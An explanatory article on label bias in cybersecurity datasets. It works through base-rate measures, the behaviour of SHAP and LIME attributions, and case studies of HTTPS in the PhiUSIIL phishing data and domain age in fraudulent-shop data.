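# Label bias in cybersecurity datasets: how protected attributes become tied to benign and malicious labels

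## Labels, protected attributes and attribution scores

Label bias in a cybersecurity dataset is an unequal split of benign and malicious labels across the values of some attribute. The attribute can be anything the dataset records about its examples, such as the connection type of a web address, the store that supplied an app, the machine that sent a packet, or the age of a person who applied for a bank account. When nearly all examples with one value are labeled malicious, a model can score well on the dataset by relying on that value. An explanation of the model may then rank the attribute highly, and a reader can mistake an effect of how the dataset was assembled for a pattern in attackers' behavior.

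These detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect examples, describe each one by a row of features, and label it benign or malicious. They hold back some rows as a test set, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its average error on the rest. The developers then report how often the model's predictions match the labels in the test set. They usually split the rows at random, so any regularity that the collection process introduced is present in both sets, and a model that uses it gets higher test accuracy.

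Security researchers rarely know the true labels for certain. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) note in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that many take malware labels from VirusTotal, which collects antivirus scanners' verdicts, and that these verdicts are not always consistent. They reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences and found sampling bias (data that do not represent the real problem) at least partly present in 90% of them. They judged that 20% had spurious correlations, which are artifacts that separate the classes but are unrelated to the security problem. The true share may be higher, because readers often cannot check for these artifacts when a paper does not try to explain its model's decisions.

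### Two terms with two meanings each

In fairness research, a protected attribute is a characteristic of a person, usually race, sex or age. The survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) defines protected attributes as features that distinguish groups that have historically had different levels of privilege but should receive equal treatment. *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods* (Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini, 2023), a computer-networking workshop paper, does not refer to historical privilege and defines a protected feature as one that the decision process should not use.

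Security papers use the term even more broadly. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) designates one "protected" field in each of four datasets, including whether a web address uses HTTPS, whether a domain is young and whether a session had failed logins. Fairness does not require treating young and old domains equally, and an intrusion detector can reasonably use failed logins. Here, "protected" marks a field whose influence the researchers want to track. In the broad sense, then, a protected attribute is one that a decision should not rest on, or one whose influence on the decision someone wants to audit.

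"Label bias" also has two meanings. Mia and Pritom use it for the uneven distribution of labels over the values of a protected field, where every label may be correct. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use it for labels that are skewed against a vulnerable group, which they create in their experiments by flipping a chosen fraction of that group's positive labels to negative. "Group-dependent label error" is a clearer name for this second meaning and leaves "label bias" for the first. The two can occur together, but the remedies differ because more accurate labels fix the error without changing an uneven distribution of correct labels.

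Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not reliably remove its influence, because it may still be possible to infer the attribute from other features, called proxies. For example, an address can be a proxy for race. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They record the classifier's AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They found that proxies combined with wrong labels can harm a disadvantaged group far more than a shortage of training examples from that group.

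### Balanced overall, skewed within groups

Class imbalance means unequal numbers of benign and malicious examples, and it is the first thing most people check. It is a separate problem from label bias. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish an excess of one class, an excess of one attribute value, and a correlation between attribute and class. A dataset can have the correlation without either excess, as in this invented attribute-label table of 2,000 examples:

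| | Malicious | Benign | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Attribute absent | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

A protected attribute can be correlated with the label even when the classes are equal in size and so are the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) describes a mixture in which the attribute matches the label in a share ρ of examples and is the opposite in the remaining 1 − ρ. If the labels are balanced in both parts, the attribute and label are each balanced in the mixture, but their correlation is 2ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.8, and the base rate, the share of a group's examples that are malicious, is nine times as high in one group as in the other.

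We can calculate four measures directly from such a table, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of malicious and benign samples with the attribute, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers without it.

- The difference in base rates is $a/(a+b) - c/(c+d)$, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, $(ad - bc)$ divided by the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals. Here it is also 0.8.
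- The odds ratio is $ad/bc$, here 81. A value of 1 means no association.
- The single-attribute rule predicts the commoner label within each group. Its accuracy here is 90%, against 50% for always guessing the majority class.

These measures can give very different results. The middle column below shows them when the attribute is still present in 90% of malicious examples and 10% of benign ones, but only one example in a hundred is malicious. The last column applies the same arithmetic to Mia and Pritom's counts for their intrusion dataset, in which 3,728 malicious and 4,231 benign sessions had failed logins, while 536 malicious and 1,042 benign sessions had none.

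| Measure | Invented table | Same attribute, 1% malicious | Failed logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, attribute present | 90% | 8.3% | 46.8% |
| Base rate, attribute absent | 10% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Odds ratio | 81 | 81 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of single-attribute rule | 90% | 99% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy of majority guess | 50% | 99% | 55.3% |

Making attacks rare leaves the odds ratio unchanged but reduces phi to a third of its previous value. It also removes the rule's gain in accuracy, because benign examples are now the majority in both groups and the rule always predicts "benign". The attribute and label can therefore be related even when the gain is zero. The failed logins are an example with real counts. Mia and Pritom call this attribute evenly distributed across the classes, and phi is small, but the base rates still differ by 13 percentage points.

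Rarity also matters because many security datasets contain a much larger share of attacks than a detector encounters in use. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign cases. If there is one attack per hundred benign cases, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

### Error rates by group

The measures so far describe a dataset, but a detector can also be measured by counting its errors separately in each group, with "malicious" as the positive prediction. A group's false-positive rate is the share of its benign examples that the detector flags. Its false-negative rate is the share of its malicious examples that the detector misses. In much fairness research, the positive outcome is a good one, such as a loan. Here a positive prediction is an accusation, and false positives affect the honest members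 of a group, so results from that research need to be applied to detectors with care.

The two recurring fairness criteria are demographic parity, which holds when the detector flags the same share of every group, and equalized odds, which holds when the groups have equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (2023) also names the two halves of equalized odds, predictive equality (equal false-positive rates) and equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates, which is equivalent to equal false-negative rates). Ruggeri and colleagues also apply the parity measure to datasets by using the recorded labels in place of the predictions, which gives the difference in base rates again. That difference is 0.196 between men and women in the training part of UCI Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income.

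On the first invented table, the single-attribute rule flags every example with the attribute and none without it. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it flags every benign example with the attribute and misses every malicious example without it. The false-positive rate is therefore 100% in the group with the attribute and zero in the other group, while the false-negative rate is zero in the group with the attribute and 100% in the other.

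A perfect detector on the same table makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it flags 90% of one group and 10% of the other, which violates demographic parity. Making it satisfy parity would require misclassifying some samples. This may be a reason to reject parity, depending on whether the 90% and 10% rates reflect anything outside the dataset.

### Where the correlation comes from

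The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides unwanted correlations into world-induced ones, which exist before anyone collects data, and sampling-induced ones, which data collection creates. For security data, it helps to split the sampling-induced kind further, giving four origins in total.

Researchers often get benign and malicious examples from different places, as when the apps in an Android dataset come from different stores. The source is then a confound, a factor tied to both the attribute and the label. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) isolates this effect in a medical experiment with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In the experiment's dataset, one hospital supplied 90% of the smaller class and 10% of the larger. With little training data, the classifier relied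 partly on the colour saturation that distinguished that hospital's images. Adding more images of the larger class helped at first, but performance fell again when the imbalance became severe, so the extra images did not remove the confound.

Researchers who need labelled attack traffic can generate it in a laboratory network where certain machines attack and others behave normally. Because these roles are fixed, every label is correct, but a machine's identifying details, such as its IP address, also predict its label. Arp and colleagues describe the general risk that if a large share of the attacks comes from one network region, the model may learn to detect an IP range instead of attack patterns.

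Labels can depend on who was checked. If investigators look harder at one group, they record more offences there, regardless of the true rates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this partial observation also multiplies each group's measured true-positive rate by a group-specific factor, which distorts the fairness measures too.

A protected attribute may be tied to a label because of a real difference in the world. Attackers may favour a technique, a tool or a kind of victim, and the attribute may reflect that preference.

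Only a real difference between groups can persist in deployment. A deployed detector receives whatever apps or traffic its users have, where the source no longer separates the classes and the testbed's attacking machines are absent. Extra checking of a group raises the number of recorded offences but not the number of actual offences. A detector trained on such labels can still appear accurate if the same people keep checking the same group, because the new labels have the same bias. If both groups in the first invented table had a base rate of 50% in deployment, the accuracy of the single-attribute rule would drop from 90% to 50%.

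Even a real difference may not last, because attackers change their habits, especially when an attribute is easy to change. If the difference does last, that doesn't make the attribute acceptable to use. The survey counts a world-induced correlation as spurious if it is irrelevant to the intended task. For example, waterbirds do appear more often over water, but a model meant to recognise birds by their characteristics should not classify them by the background. Similarly, Arp and colleagues note that in security the same correlation can be an artifact for one objective and a valid signal for another, and they advise researchers to define the objective in advance.

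### How a base rate enters a prediction

Nothing in ordinary training steers a model away from such an attribute. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that minimising average loss takes no account of which features are legitimate, so when attribute and label correlate strongly and the attribute is easier to learn than the alternatives, the model will favour it. Bayes' rule shows how much weight it deserves *on the training data*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For an example with attribute value $a$ and other features $x$,

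$$\ln\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x,a)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x,a)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{malicious},a)}{P(x\mid \text{benign},a)} + \ln\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid a)}{P(\text{benign}\mid a)}.$$

The middle expression is the evidence from the other features, judged within the group. The expression on the right is the group's base rate in log-odds form, a constant added to the prediction for every member of the group.

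In the invented table, that constant is ln 9, about +2.20, for examples with the attribute and −2.20 for those without. Suppose two examples, one from each group, have identical other features, and in both groups those features are four times as common among benign examples as among malicious ones. The features contribute −1.39 to each score. The example with the attribute ends at +0.81, a 69% probability of being malicious, and the one without it ends at −3.58, a 2.7% probability. The scores differ by 4.39, the logarithm of the odds ratio of 81.

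Balancing the classes does not remove the attribute term. Yang and colleagues factor the probability of a label into terms for the core features, the attribute and the overall class frequency. In the invented table, the class term is already neutral, and all of the distortion comes from the attribute term.

The base-rate term can be subtracted, though. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, show that to maximize average accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute, a classifier should subtract from each label's ordinary score the logarithm of how often that label occurs together with the example's attribute value. For examples with the attribute, the two joint frequencies are 0.45 and 0.05, and their logarithms differ by ln 9, which is exactly the base-rate term. This correction is a good idea when the correlation is an accident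 of data collection, but it discards information when the difference is real and the decision may legitimately use it.

Removing the attribute from the input is a weak remedy when another feature is a strong proxy for it. Without the attribute, the model averages over the groups, weighting each by its probability given the other features. A strong proxy makes one of those weights close to 1, so the prediction still reflects that group's base rate. The relative sizes of the groups also affect a model fitted to the pooled data. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) derives that increasing one group's share, without changing anything within either group, raises the log-odds of the positive class at exactly those feature values where that group's members are more likely to be positive than the other group's.

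### How SHAP and LIME assign scores

An attribution score is a number that an explanation method gives a feature to represent how much it changed a prediction. Most of the cases in security use one of two methods.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one example and its average output.

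1. Choose a set of background examples and average the model's output over them. This is the base value.
2. Pick a subset $S$ of the features. Hold those at the values they have in the example under explanation, fill in the rest from the background examples, and average the model's outputs. Call the result $v(S)$.
3. Add the feature of interest, $i$, to the subset, recompute, and record the change $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$.
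4. Do this for every subset that lacks $i$, and take the average of the changes with weights $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$, where $M$ is the number of features. This equals the average change over all orders in which the features could arrive.

The base value and all the scores add up to the model's output. The number of feature subsets doubles with each new feature, so software usually samples them or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

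Filling in the missing features from background examples treats the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee state this as a simplifying assumption, while their underlying definition uses averages conditional on the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that SHAP's uniqueness theorem, which people often cite as a reason to trust SHAP scores, applies only once someone has chosen the function $v$, and that different choices give different scores.

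*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which fits a simple model near one example. LIME generates altered copies of the example, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and records the output of the model being explained for each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original example. It then selects a few features and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, using the regression coefficients as the attribution scores.

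Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose an artifact much like label bias in a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The classifier had 94% accuracy on held-out data, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. It is easy to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but a technical field in a security dataset is much less likely to look out of place.

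Both methods query the model on artificial examples, many of which could not exist in real network data. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, list rules that real traffic records obey, such as that a maximum is at least as large as the mean and that TCP-specific flags are zero for other protocols. They built a version of LIME that samples differently and repairs examples that violate these rules. In six of their twelve combinations of model and dataset, standard LIME had picked the same top features on every repeated run. With the new version, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575, where 1 is perfect. Because they changed the sampling and added the repair together, the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. It does show that standard LIME's perfect repeatability came partly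 from how it generated its artificial examples.

### The score of a binary attribute

For a linear model the SHAP calculation collapses to a short formula. Let the output be $f(x) = c + \sum_j b_j x_j$ and treat the features as independent. Then

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j\in S} b_j x_j + \sum_{j\notin S} b_j E[X_j].$$

Adding feature $i$ to the subset replaces $b_i E[X_i]$ with $b_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The change is $b_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ for every subset, so the weighted average of the changes is also $b_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. Lundberg and Lee give this result as Linear SHAP. They list the model's intercept as the base value, but the base value is the average prediction, which equals the intercept only if the features' mean contributions sum to zero.

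Now let the feature be a binary attribute with coefficient $b > 0$, present in a share $p$ of the examples. Its mean is $p$. An example with the attribute gets the score $b(1-p)$, and one without it gets $-bp$. These average to zero over the dataset, so a global ranking uses the mean absolute value:

$$p \cdot b(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot bp = 2bp(1-p).$$

If the coefficient is negative, its absolute value replaces $b$. The expression peaks at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $b/2$, and falls toward zero as the attribute becomes very rare or nearly universal.

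Logistic regression is a convenient check because it is linear in the log-odds. When it is fitted to the first invented table with the attribute as its only feature, the coefficient is ln 81, or 4.39. With $p = 1/2$, the SHAP value is +2.20 for examples that have the attribute and −2.20 for the rest. These values are exact and match the base-rate terms from Bayes' rule, but they reflect only the counts in the table.

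Computing the scores for the same model on data where only 5% of examples have the attribute lowers the attribute's mean absolute score from 2.20 to 0.42. The attribute may then rank lower even though the model hasn't changed, because the ranking depends on the chosen dataset as well as the model.

Proxies also make attribution scores harder to interpret, even when the scores are calculated correctly. Suppose a second feature is an exact copy of the protected attribute and the model uses only the copy. If the attribution method treats features as independent, the copy gets all the credit and the protected attribute scores zero. If the method uses conditional averages, each gets half, because knowing either feature reveals the other. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that SHAP spreads credit over a protected attribute and its proxies in ways that are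 technically correct but misleading about where discrimination comes from. Ruggeri and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and a third method on income and credit data. They found that the explanations often failed to identify individual biased predictions, and they warned against relying on them to guarantee fairness.

An attribution score does not establish a cause either. SHAP and LIME change a model's inputs and record its outputs, without changing the process that produced the labels. In the logistic regression above, an attacker who can switch the attribute off lowers the detector's predicted probability of maliciousness from 90% to 10% (a drop of 4.39 log-odds units) without changing the attack.

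## Web addresses and online shops: HTTPS and the age of a domain

Mia and Pritom published attribute-label tables for two datasets of websites. One contains phishing and legitimate web addresses, and its protected attribute is whether the address uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. The other contains fraudulent and honest online shops, and its protected attribute is whether the shop's domain name is young. (One passage of their paper swaps the two attributes, but the row totals show which dataset each belongs to.) Each attribute predicts the label well on its own. Much of the HTTPS correlation probably comes from how the addresses were collected. For domain age, there is also good reason to expect a real difference between honest and fraudulent shops.

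### HTTPS in PhiUSIIL

The address dataset is called PhiUSIIL. Its creators, Prasad and Chandra (2024), in *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL (Website)*, describe 134,850 legitimate and 100,945 phishing addresses, with features computed from each address and from the source code of its page. Researchers still train detectors on it, as in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026). These are Mia and Pritom's counts by connection type:

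| | Phishing | Legitimate | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With HTTPS | 49,689 | 134,850 | 184,539 | 26.9% |
| Without HTTPS | 51,256 | 0 | 51,256 | 100% |
| Total | 100,945 | 134,850 | 235,795 | 42.8% |

The single-attribute rule calls every HTTPS address legitimate and every other address phishing. It is right about 134,850 + 51,256 = 186,106 addresses, or 78.9%, while always guessing "legitimate" is right for 57.2%. The base rates differ by 73 percentage points. The phi coefficient, ignoring its sign, is

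$$\frac{134{,}850 \times 51{,}256}{\sqrt{184{,}539 \times 51{,}256 \times 100{,}945 \times 134{,}850}} \approx 0.61.$$

The odds ratio is not useful here because one cell of the table is zero, which makes the ratio either zero or infinite, depending on which connection type counts as having the attribute. Similarly, a logistic regression with HTTPS as its only feature has no finite best coefficient, because a larger one always fits the table slightly better. Most software penalizes large coefficients, which gives a finite estimate that depends on the strength of the penalty.

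### The empty cell

The rule misses 49.2% of the phishing addresses and never flags a legitimate one, but only because every legitimate address in PhiUSIIL uses HTTPS. The false-positive rate among addresses without HTTPS is therefore undefined, so nobody can use this dataset to check whether a detector satisfies equalized odds across connection types.

Training on PhiUSIIL also doesn't determine how a model will treat legitimate sites without HTTPS. Two models could agree on every address in the dataset even though one would flag all such sites and the other none. They would have the same training loss and test accuracy, so which one training produces depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates to cases the data doesn't cover.

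The difference could be large in practice. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* puts phishing at roughly 1% of real inbound traffic. Suppose that 2% of legitimate addresses lack HTTPS and that phishing addresses split between HTTP and HTTPS as they do in PhiUSIIL. Out of 10,000 addresses, flagging every one without HTTPS would then catch 51 of the 100 phishing addresses but also flag 198 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

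Testing at a realistic base rate would not expose this problem. If someone discarded phishing addresses at random until they made up 1% of PhiUSIIL, the rule would still have no false positives. The legitimate addresses that PhiUSIIL lacks have to come from another source.

### How the legitimate addresses were chosen

The dataset's official page gives the class totals and explains the label coding, but not how the addresses were selected. In an earlier deposit, Prasad and Chandra's *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL Dataset* (2023), the section on steps to reproduce the data only refers readers to the journal article. The legitimate addresses came from the Open PageRank Initiative and the phishing addresses from PhishTank, OpenPhish and MalwareWorld, which publish lists of reported sites. Open PageRank offers a list of the top 10 million domains, which *PhiShark2026* (2026), a newer phishing dataset,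 also cites.

A list of domains lacks the "http" or "https" that begins a full web address, so whoever builds the dataset has to add one or visit each site and record where the browser ends up. The choice of method can therefore create the HTTPS feature, or at least change it.

A hundred rows of the published data suggest that this happened. Every legitimate address among them starts with "https" and "www" and has nothing after the domain. In the phishing rows whose file names start with "mw", which probably stands for MalwareWorld, every address starts with "http" and "www", even when the domain is a customer's subdomain at a hosting company, where "www" would be unusual. Most of the other phishing addresses use HTTPS. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds for the whole file, the HTTPS feature partly reflects which list an address came from. That would also help explain why all 134,850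 legitimate addresses use HTTPS.

HTTPS used to be better evidence that a site was honest. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020) counts it as an indicator of legitimacy because most phishing sites did not use it. But a certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain, and attackers can now get one for free in minutes. Even in PhiUSIIL, about half of the phishing addresses have HTTPS.

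Later datasets also draw their legitimate addresses from popular sites. *A feature-engineered dataset of benign and phishing URLs for machine learning* takes its 100,000 benign addresses from educational, governmental and highly ranked commercial domains, and its phishing addresses mainly from PhishTank. *PhishVN*, a Vietnamese dataset, also uses lists of top sites, but it records the source of every row and includes a copy of each address without the "http" or "https" prefix. An auditor can use the source column to check whether an attribute varies by source within a class, and a developer can train on the copies without the prefix.

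That second option matters for detectors that read the address as a string of characters. Deleting the HTTPS column has no effect on them if the address still begins with "http" or "https". Removing "https" from the address also leaves a strong proxy if nearly all legitimate addresses are bare home pages with "www".

### What the full models learned about HTTPS

Mia and Pritom trained four ordinary models on PhiUSIIL. Logistic regression reached 99.12% accuracy, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) reached 99.64%, and two neural networks reached 99.76% and 99.93%.

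HTTPS alone can't produce these numbers. The single-attribute rule's errors are all phishing addresses with HTTPS, which make up 21.1% of the data, while logistic regression is wrong on only 0.88% of the data. Even if all its errors were phishing addresses with HTTPS, logistic regression would still catch about 96% of those addresses. So other features separate the classes almost perfectly among addresses with HTTPS. Test accuracy can't show whether those features describe phishing or the same collection process.

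The SHAP ranking for the XGBoost model put HTTPS second, with a mean absolute score of 0.1. Mia and Pritom explained the model's probability output, so on average HTTPS moved a prediction by about ten percentage points. For comparison, a model with HTTPS as its only feature would predict a phishing probability of 0.269 with HTTPS and 1 without it, a difference of 0.731. The share of addresses with HTTPS is 0.783. The formula for a binary attribute then gives

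$$2 \times 0.731 \times 0.783 \times 0.217 \approx 0.25.$$

The full model relies on HTTPS less than half as much as a model that uses only HTTPS, but HTTPS is still its second most important feature.

There are two reasons to interpret this score cautiously. First, Mia and Pritom removed features that were strongly correlated with others before training, which left 19. Some of the removed features might have shared the importance assigned to HTTPS. Second, the dataset has no legitimate addresses without HTTPS. To score HTTPS for a legitimate address, SHAP replaces its connection type with values from background examples, about a fifth of which lack HTTPS. This creates legitimate-looking addresses without HTTPS, and the model's output for them is an extrapolation that can't be checked against the dataset's labels.

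### Domain age in the online-shop data

The second dataset is much smaller, with 1,140 shops and 18 features for each. Janavičiūtė, Liutkevičius and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Possible Feature Combinations for the Detection of Fraudulent Online Shops*. They wanted a detector light enough for a browser add-on, so they chose features that a program can get from the address, the page source or a quick query to an outside service such as WHOIS, a public record of domain registrations. The researchers call a domain young if its owner registered it within the last 400 days.

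| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 504 | 86 | 590 | 85.4% |
| Domain not young | 75 | 475 | 550 | 13.6% |
| Total | 579 | 561 | 1,140 | 50.8% |

The classes are nearly equal in size, and so are the age groups, but the base rates differ by 72 percentage points, phi is 0.72, and the odds ratio is (504 × 475)/(86 × 75) ≈ 37. The rule that calls young domains fraudulent classifies 979 shops correctly, or 85.9%. Mia and Pritom's best model, a neural network, reached 90.9% with all the features they kept, and their logistic regression reached 88.3%. Always guessing the majority class would score 50.8%. The best model improves on that by about 40 percentage points, and age alone improves on it by about 35. In PhiUSIIL, HTTPS alone accounts for about 22 of the 43 points gained.

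Janavičiūtė and colleagues had also found that domain age was the dominant feature. They trained seven types of model on different combinations of features and listed the 45 combinations that gave the best accuracy for their size. Domain age is in all 45. The stronger evidence comes from the 14 combinations of one to five features, because they tried every possibility at those sizes. For the 23 combinations of 6 to 13 features, they put age into every candidate in advance to save computing time.

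The best combinations reached an accuracy of 0.9693, against 0.9167 for a decision tree that used domain age alone. Training used 80% of the shops and left 228 for testing, so the difference is 12 shops. Picking the best result from so many combinations also tends to exaggerate the gain.

### Shops with hidden registration dates

Janavičiūtė and colleagues originally code domain age with three values: 0 for an old domain, 1 for a young one and 2 for a registration date hidden because of privacy rules. The binary table has no third value, but the published accuracies suggest how the hidden dates are coded there.

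With age as the only feature, linear models reached an accuracy of 0.8596, and decision trees reached 0.9167. A linear model's score can only rise or only fall as the age code goes from 0 to 2, so it can separate old domains or hidden dates from the rest, but not young domains, which have the middle code. Because a tree can also separate young domains, its higher accuracy suggests that shops with hidden dates are mostly honest and that the linear models wrongly grouped them with the young ones. The linear models' accuracy is also almost exactly the 85.9% that the binary table gives, so the table probably counts hidden dates as young too.

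The two scores differ by 13 of the 228 test shops, equivalent to about 65 in the whole dataset. If the inference is right, hidden dates could account for most of the 86 honest shops in the "young" row. A detector built on the binary attribute would then penalize many honest shops because of a registry's privacy policy rather than their age. An audit of this dataset should keep all three values.

### How the importance of age depends on the sample

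A logistic regression fitted to the binary table with age as its only feature has a coefficient equal to the log odds ratio, ln 37.1 ≈ 3.61. The share of young domains is 590/1,140 = 0.5175. By the formula for a binary attribute, the mean absolute SHAP score is

$$2 \times 3.61 \times 0.5175 \times 0.4825 \approx 1.80$$

in log-odds units.

If only 5% of shops have young domains and that population also serves as the background, the same model's mean absolute score falls to 2 × 3.61 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34, much as in the invented example. Yet the score of an individual young shop nearly doubles:

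| | Original sample | 5% young |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score of age | 1.80 | 0.34 |
| Score of age for a young shop | +1.74 | +3.43 |
| Base value | +0.02 | −1.67 |
| Model's output for a young shop | +1.77 | +1.77 |

The model's output for a young shop still corresponds to an 85.4% probability of fraud, but the amount attributed to age has grown. Because young shops are now rare, the average prediction is lower, and age has to account for a larger difference from that average. An auditor who looked only at the global ranking might conclude that age hardly matters, even though every new shop's owner would see it as the decisive factor.

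The drop comes from the choice of background. If the auditor explained the shops in the new population but kept the original background, the mean would be about 1.86, slightly higher than at the start. It is therefore hard to interpret a published importance score without knowing which examples were explained and which were used as the background.

Two explanation methods can also rank domain age differently on the same data. For one of Mia and Pritom's neural networks, SHAP ranked it first in more than 60% of cases, while LIME always ranked it third. Neither rank measures how much of the correlation between domain age and the labels would hold outside the dataset.

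### Domain age as a real signal

Some of the link between a domain's age and its label would probably survive. Janavičiūtė and colleagues point out that fraudsters set up shops quickly and abandon the domains after use, whereas an honest shop wants to keep a name that its customers know. Some honest shops in their data had registered their domains more than 25 years earlier. By December 2023, when the *Fraudulent and Legitimate Online Shops Dataset* (2023) came out, most of the fake shops recorded that June and July were unreachable. Age is also harder to fake than HTTPS, because an attacker can add a certificate at once but has to wait for a new domain to age, or buy or break into an old one.

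The sampling probably exaggerates the signal, though. According to the dataset's documentation, the fraudulent shops came from public warning lists and a list on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The honest ones came from organizations that certify shops, such as Trusted Shops, and from the traffic-ranking site Similarweb, and the researchers added some well-known shops themselves. Shops need time to get certified, attract traffic or become well known, so an honest shop that opened last month had little chance of being included, while a fraudulent shop of the same age could be included once someone reported it.

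The table can't separate the real difference from this selection effect. In the sample, 15.3% of honest shops count as young. If the true figure were 40% and the figure for fraudulent shops stayed the same, the accuracy of the age rule on a sample with the same class sizes would fall from 85.9% to about 74%. Young domains would still be more common among fraudulent shops, but by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5.7. To find the true figure, researchers could draw honest shops from recent domain registrations and check them by hand.

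Even with the dataset's own percentages, the rule would be a bad reason to block a shop. If 100 of 10,000 shops (1%) were fraudulent, the rule would flag 87 of them and about 1,518 honest shops, so only one flagged shop in 18 would be fraudulent. The honest shops it flagged would all have new or hidden registrations, and the owner of a new shop could do nothing except wait up to 400 days. It makes more sense to use age to decide which shops to check further.

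Removing age from the model would not fully solve this problem either. Janavičiūtė and colleagues also record whether a shop has reviews on Trustpilot or SiteJabber and whether it appears in Tranco, a list of the million most visited domains. They explain that fraudulent shops rarely last long enough to collect reviews or attract that many visitors. An honest shop in its first few weeks has also had little time to do so, so all three features are proxies for age.

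Domain age may also be a weaker signal for phishing pages in general than for shops. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common domains in phishing addresses often belong to legitimate services where users can host their own content, such as Vercel and Blogspot. A new page on one of these services has a domain that is years old.

### Benign pages from real browsing

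PhreshPhish is a phishing dataset meant to avoid several of these faults. Dalton and colleagues at the software company OpenText have revised it since its first release, and it now covers July 2024 to December 2025. It contains about 617,000 pages, including 250,000 phishing pages. The phishing addresses come from PhishTank and two other reporting services. Most of the benign addresses come from the anonymized browsing records of more than six million users of Webroot, a security product. The other benign addresses come from search results for brands that phishers often imitate.

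This changes which benign pages the detector learns from. A list of popular domains yields home pages, but people also visit articles, product pages and search results, which usually have a longer path, the part of an address after the domain. In PhreshPhish, at least three quarters of benign addresses have a path of 17 characters or more, and at least three quarters of phishing addresses have one of 14 or fewer. In the PhiUSIIL rows described above, the legitimate addresses have no path. If a detector learned from PhiUSIIL to associate a long path with phishing, that association would be reversed in PhreshPhish.

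The new data can therefore also be classified fairly well using a single attribute. A rule that calls an address benign if its path has at least 15 characters would be right for at least 75% of each class. This may reflect a real difference between the pages that people visit and the pages that phishers send them to. It may also arise because the benign addresses come from browsing records and the phishing addresses come from reports. Either way, drawing benign pages from real use has replaced one correlation with another, which also needs to be audited.

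Hosting companies often take phishing pages down quickly, so a program that visits late may save an error message and label it phishing. To avoid this, Dalton and colleagues visited addresses in real browsers within minutes of a report, then removed failed pages with automatic filters and manual checks. When they applied the same cleaning to two older datasets, they rejected 65.5% of the phishing pages and 35.6% of the benign pages in one, and 43.8% and 14.6% in the other. A model trained on the uncleaned datasets could have raised its accuracy by learning to label error messages as phishing.

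Dalton and colleagues tested only on pages collected later than the training pages of the same class, and dropped those that closely resembled a training page. They then built 975 test sets in which phishing makes up 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the pages. The sets with the lowest rates contain very few phishing pages, so they drew hundreds of these sets and averaged the results. The table shows precision, the share of alarms that are correct, when each detector's threshold is set to catch 90% of phishing pages. The 24% column is the full benchmark, before they lowered the share of phishing pages.

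| Detector | 24% phishing | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 89.6% | 59.5% | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| Small neural network | 90.5% | 61.4% | 23.4% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 97.5% | 85.8% | 54.3% | 8.9% |
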